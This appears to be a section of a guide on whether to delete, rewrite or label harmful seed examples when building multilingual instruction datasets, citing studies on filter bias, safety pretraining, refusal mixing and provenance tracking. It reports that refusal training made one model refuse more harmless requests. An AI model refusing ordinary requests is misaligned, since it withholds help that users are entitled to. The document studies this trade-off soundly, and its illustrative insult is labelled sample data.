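Suppose a volunteer wrote the request "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What should I say to her?" and the answer "Tell her she's too stupid to own a dog." The builder plans to translate every pair into nine other languages.

| Choice | What the builder keeps | Rows after translation | Insulting answers if a later user drops the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the seed | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
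| Replace the answer | The request, with advice to explain the problem and ask if the dog could sleep indoors | 10 | 0 |
| Label it, but don't expand it | The original pair, with its answer labelled as an insult | 1 | 1 |
| Expand it with the label | The original pair and nine translations, all labelled | 10 | 10 |

Replacement works best here because the request is harmless and worth having in ten languages. The labelled pairs are useful for training or testing a detector, but a developer who wants a polite assistant has to leave them out of ordinary training.

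If the request had been "Write my neighbour an insulting note about her dog", a new answer could be a refusal that offers a firm but polite note instead. The request would still need a harm label, because a rewriting step might make it nastier.

### The case for deletion

Labels are easily lost when people merge datasets, and deletion doesn't depend on them. Deletion is also the obvious choice for material that is illegal to keep. In a language with thousands of seeds, losing a few makes little difference.

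Removing flagged seeds may not prevent a model from learning to refuse questions about dangerous material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering a subject such as medicine out of the pretraining data, the general text a model is trained on before instruction tuning, and then training the model to refuse questions on that subject. The model only has to distinguish unfamiliar text from familiar text. The paper notes that recognising toxicity is harder, because toxic sentences use words the model has seen elsewhere.

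### Whose text do false flags remove?

In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large web dataset whose makers had removed pages containing words from a list. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dodge's team found such lists suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people and sex educators, along with harmless mentions of body parts. Hartmann and colleagues' review found that detectors also flag African-American English too often.

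Some filters remove text about different groups more unevenly than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on English web text that mentioned named people. One filter, a list of sexual words, removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. Another, Perspective, removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of the sentences about each group.

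Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues studied English sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. In these sentences, Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of mentions of transgender people and 21.5% of mentions of cisgender people. It flagged 30.1% of mentions of women and 19.4% of mentions of men. These gaps don't show how often Llama Guard flags ordinary mentions, and part of them may come from sexual advertising, which it could be right to flag.

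Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept about nine in ten of those that the filters or guards had flagged. Because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the tools disagreed, this share isn't a false alarm rate. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of losing it, so they sometimes kept text they didn't consider harmless. But some flags were plainly wrong. One classifier flagged a description of how doctors examine a wart, and Qwen3Guard labelled it "controversial".

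Historical material has the same problem. In *Safety Pretraining*, for example, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, as a conversation between a parent and child. The rewrite kept the history and explained why the picture was terrible.

All of this evidence comes from English web text, and nobody appears to have measured which groups lose seeds when a builder filters a multilingual pool. The loss of seeds in small languages is easier to estimate. M2Lingual used 100 Aya Dataset seeds per language. If a guard wrongly flagged them as often as Qwen3Guard flagged Tiny Aya's answers to harmless but alarming-sounding requests, automatic deletion would remove about ten Swahili seeds but only one or two English ones. With six rewrites per seed, Swahili would also lose about 60 rewrites. Ordinary seeds should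 trigger fewer flags than those requests did. But a builder could replace deleted English seeds from thousands of unused pairs, while Kurdish has no unused pairs.

### Does removing harmful text work better than labelling it?

The closest experiments are on pretraining data, not instruction seeds. Maini and colleagues scored web text for risk from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They then instruction-tuned each model on data that included safety examples, trained it further on maths problems, which tends to weaken safety, and tested it with harmful requests.

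| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a risk score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus safer rewrites of text scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on text scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such content is harmful | 20.0% |

Removing the risky text did not make the model safer, but this is weak evidence against deleting a few confirmed harmful seeds. The filter discarded everything with a score above 0, including mild material, and measured harm rose by only five points. Measured harm fell after rewriting and adding refusals, which is better evidence for replacing harmful answers.

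Maini and colleagues also placed a warning tag in risky passages during pretraining, and designed a generation method that avoids continuations likely to lead to it. With the tags, the success rate fell to about 8%. It was about 30% when they added tags only during instruction tuning, to a model pretrained on ordinary web text. Seeds enter training during instruction tuning, so the 30% figure is more relevant to a seed pool. However, only the safer model had also been trained on the rewritten text and refusals, so the two models differed in more than the timing of the tags.

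Developers can also use labels to change how a model learns from flagged text. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of a small model, OLMo 1B, on a mixture that was about 5% Reddit posts containing toxic text. The toxic words stayed in the model's input, but the training did not encourage the model to predict them. The model learned to recognise toxicity better than one trained only on the non-toxic sentences, without producing more toxic text.

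Instruction tuning on a harmful request with a good answer works in much the same way if only the answer counts towards the loss. The model reads the request but doesn't learn to write it. If the answer is harmful and is also excluded from the loss, a single request-answer pair leaves nothing to learn from. In a longer conversation, the model could still learn from other turns, such as a polite reply to an insult.

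Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the model for predicting toxic words. They limited the penalty to text that the classifier scored above 0.99, because penalising less certain cases slightly damaged the model. Even then, the model became worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. Wrongly flagging harmless text therefore does more damage when developers use the labels to penalise a model than when they use them to skip text.

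Dangerous knowledge raises a different problem, because harmless questions often cover the same subject. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) put a marker before hazardous sentences about biology, then trained models to answer dangerous questions after the marker and refuse them without it. Their main model's correct answers to hazardous questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while its average score on ordinary subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Refusal training without the marked answers reduced the two figures to 1.9% and 47.9%. Lee and colleagues didn't test deletion. Their method depends on a company keeping the model's weights private and controlling the marker, so it offers little support for publishing dangerous answers in an open dataset.

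Expanding labelled toxic text can be useful too. In *From One to Many*, Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024) translated 3,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic English comments into eight languages. They used the two sets to steer a model away from words typical of the toxic comments. In languages with plenty of data, toxicity fell by an average of 38% with translated comments and 33% with comments originally written in those languages. This supports translating some labelled insults for a detector or a steering method, but the translations should stay in a separate file from ordinary training data.

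### Mixing in refusals

Harmful requests with good answers may also repair some of the safety that a model loses during instruction tuning. Nikkumbh and colleagues added 47 of Tiny Aya's own refusals (18 in English, 13 in Korean and 16 in Chinese) to the 1,800 harmless rows that had made its Korean answers less safe, using either one copy of each refusal or five. They also tried SafeGrad, which adjusts training steps so that they conflict less with the same refusals.

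The table gives averages from the two runs that the team used to compare the repairs.

| Model | Korean answers to harmful requests flagged | Harmless English requests refused | Harmless Korean requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.2% | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| Trained without a repair | 17.2% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| With one copy of each refusal | 8.4% | 14.8% | 9.4% |
| With five copies | 6.2% | 15.0% | 10.6% |
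| With SafeGrad | 8.9% | 9.8% | 7.2% |

Including one copy of each refusal in the training data removed most of the rise in flagged answers, though these copies made up only about 2.5% of the rows. The model also refused more harmless English requests, about one in seven compared with one in ten before training. Those requests sounded alarming, so it probably refuses everyday questions less often.

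Nobody read the repaired models' answers, and Qwen3Guard may respond to the wording of an explicit refusal, which would exaggerate the benefit. The 47 requests came from the same collection as the test requests, although the two sets didn't overlap. The repair dealt with damage from harmless training data, so it doesn't show that refusals can cancel out harmful seeds.

A builder can make a similar mixture from a pool that has already been screened. They can pair the confirmed harmful requests with refusals or safer alternatives, and keep proper answers for harmless requests that a detector wrongly flagged, such as questions about warts. Including both might limit the unnecessary refusals, but Nikkumbh and colleagues didn't test that combination.

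### How a label follows a seed

A label should pass to a new example only as far as the harmful text does. The lineage record for the barking-dog seed could look like this:

| Identifier | Made from | Step | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | – | Written by a volunteer | Judged harmless | Judged harmful: insult |
| 412-a | 412 | Greek translation | Inherited: harmless | Inherited: harmful |
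| 412-b | 412 | Rewritten request, new answer | Never judged | Never judged |
| 412-c | 412-b | Added turns | Never judged | Never judged |

The Greek translation inherits both labels because it reuses both texts. "Inherited" means that nobody has judged the Greek itself, which may be milder or ruder than the original. The rewritten pair has a new answer, so marking it harmful would be a guess. It still links to seed 412, so a reviewer knows where to look.

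If someone discovers the insult only after expansion, the builder can search for every row made from seed 412, then every row made from those, and so on until none are left. The builder can then withdraw the seed and all these rows at once, and restore any that readers find harmless.

Maheshwary and colleagues instead removed individual M2Lingual outputs that OpenAI's service had flagged. Suppose a harmful request has 12 rows in its family, roughly the number in M2Lingual for each Aya Dataset seed, and a detector catches each row with a probability of 30%. Removing only flagged rows would leave an average of 8.4. But the chance that the detector flags at least one row is

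1 − 0.7¹² ≈ 98.6%.

If the builder checks the whole family of related rows whenever any one is flagged, they would almost certainly find the harmful request if the detector missed each row independently. The real chance is lower, because a detector that misses one row will often miss similar ones for the same reason.

The builder has to record which seed produced each example during expansion. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, point out that two different seeds can produce an identical example, so later analysis of the example alone can't show which seed it came from. They recommend also recording the versions of the generator, prompt and code, the filter results, and the training runs that used the example. They couldn't fully trace the recordings in their own collection of synthetic Japanese speech, partly because they had stored model names that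 pointed to whichever version was current.

Existing software can do much of this work. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool that gives each example a permanent identifier and a history that later steps can add to but not change. The tool can check for toxicity before generating anything. It saves rejected examples in a separate file with the reasons, so a builder can review false flags later, which a script that silently deletes rows doesn't allow. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes another generation tool, notes that dropped examples are often as useful during development as the finished records.

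A withdrawal may also need to extend to other people's datasets. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) started with 83 popular datasets and used language models to read their documentation and trace their sources. They found 430 datasets with 971 links between them, many of which nobody had clearly documented. Caco-1.3M, for example, contained 38% of the questions in a maths test. Its makers hadn't included the test directly, but the questions were already in its sources. Harmful seeds could spread in the same way, though Li and colleagues didn't look for them.

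Publishing a list of withdrawn identifiers with each new release would help other builders if they had kept the identifiers. Withdrawing rows doesn't change a model already trained on them, so its developers would have to test it and perhaps retrain it.

### What a dataset card should say

Stranisci and Hardmeier examined 55 reports on language models and found that recent ones often describe filtering only in general terms. Later users can't tell from a statement such as "we removed harmful content" what the developers looked for or which languages they checked.

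The definition should distinguish harmful text from text about a harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) does this by sorting web pages into "Safe", "Topical" and "Toxic" for each kind of harm. A history of lynching would be "Topical", while a page celebrating lynching would be "Toxic".

Maini and colleagues propose a "Data Safety Report Card" that shows how risk scores are spread across a dataset and how often phrases linked to each kind of harm appear. A seed pool's card also needs to show who or what checked the seeds. An invented pool of 5,000 seeds, with 100 in each of 50 languages, could have this entry:

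| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Toxicity and advice that could cause injury; separate judgements of requests and answers; discussion of a harm doesn't count |
| Detector | Name, exact version, threshold and date |
| Languages checked | 40 with the detector and 4 by readers alone, all named |
| Read by people | 1,040 seeds: all 40 that the detector flagged, 600 random unflagged ones, and all 400 in the four languages without a detector |
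| Judged by the detector only | 3,360 seeds |
| Never judged | 600 seeds, in six named languages |
| Action taken | Numbers deleted, given new answers, or kept with a label |

The card should give the same counts for each language, along with the number of harmful seeds that readers found. It should also record whether anyone checked the expanded data.
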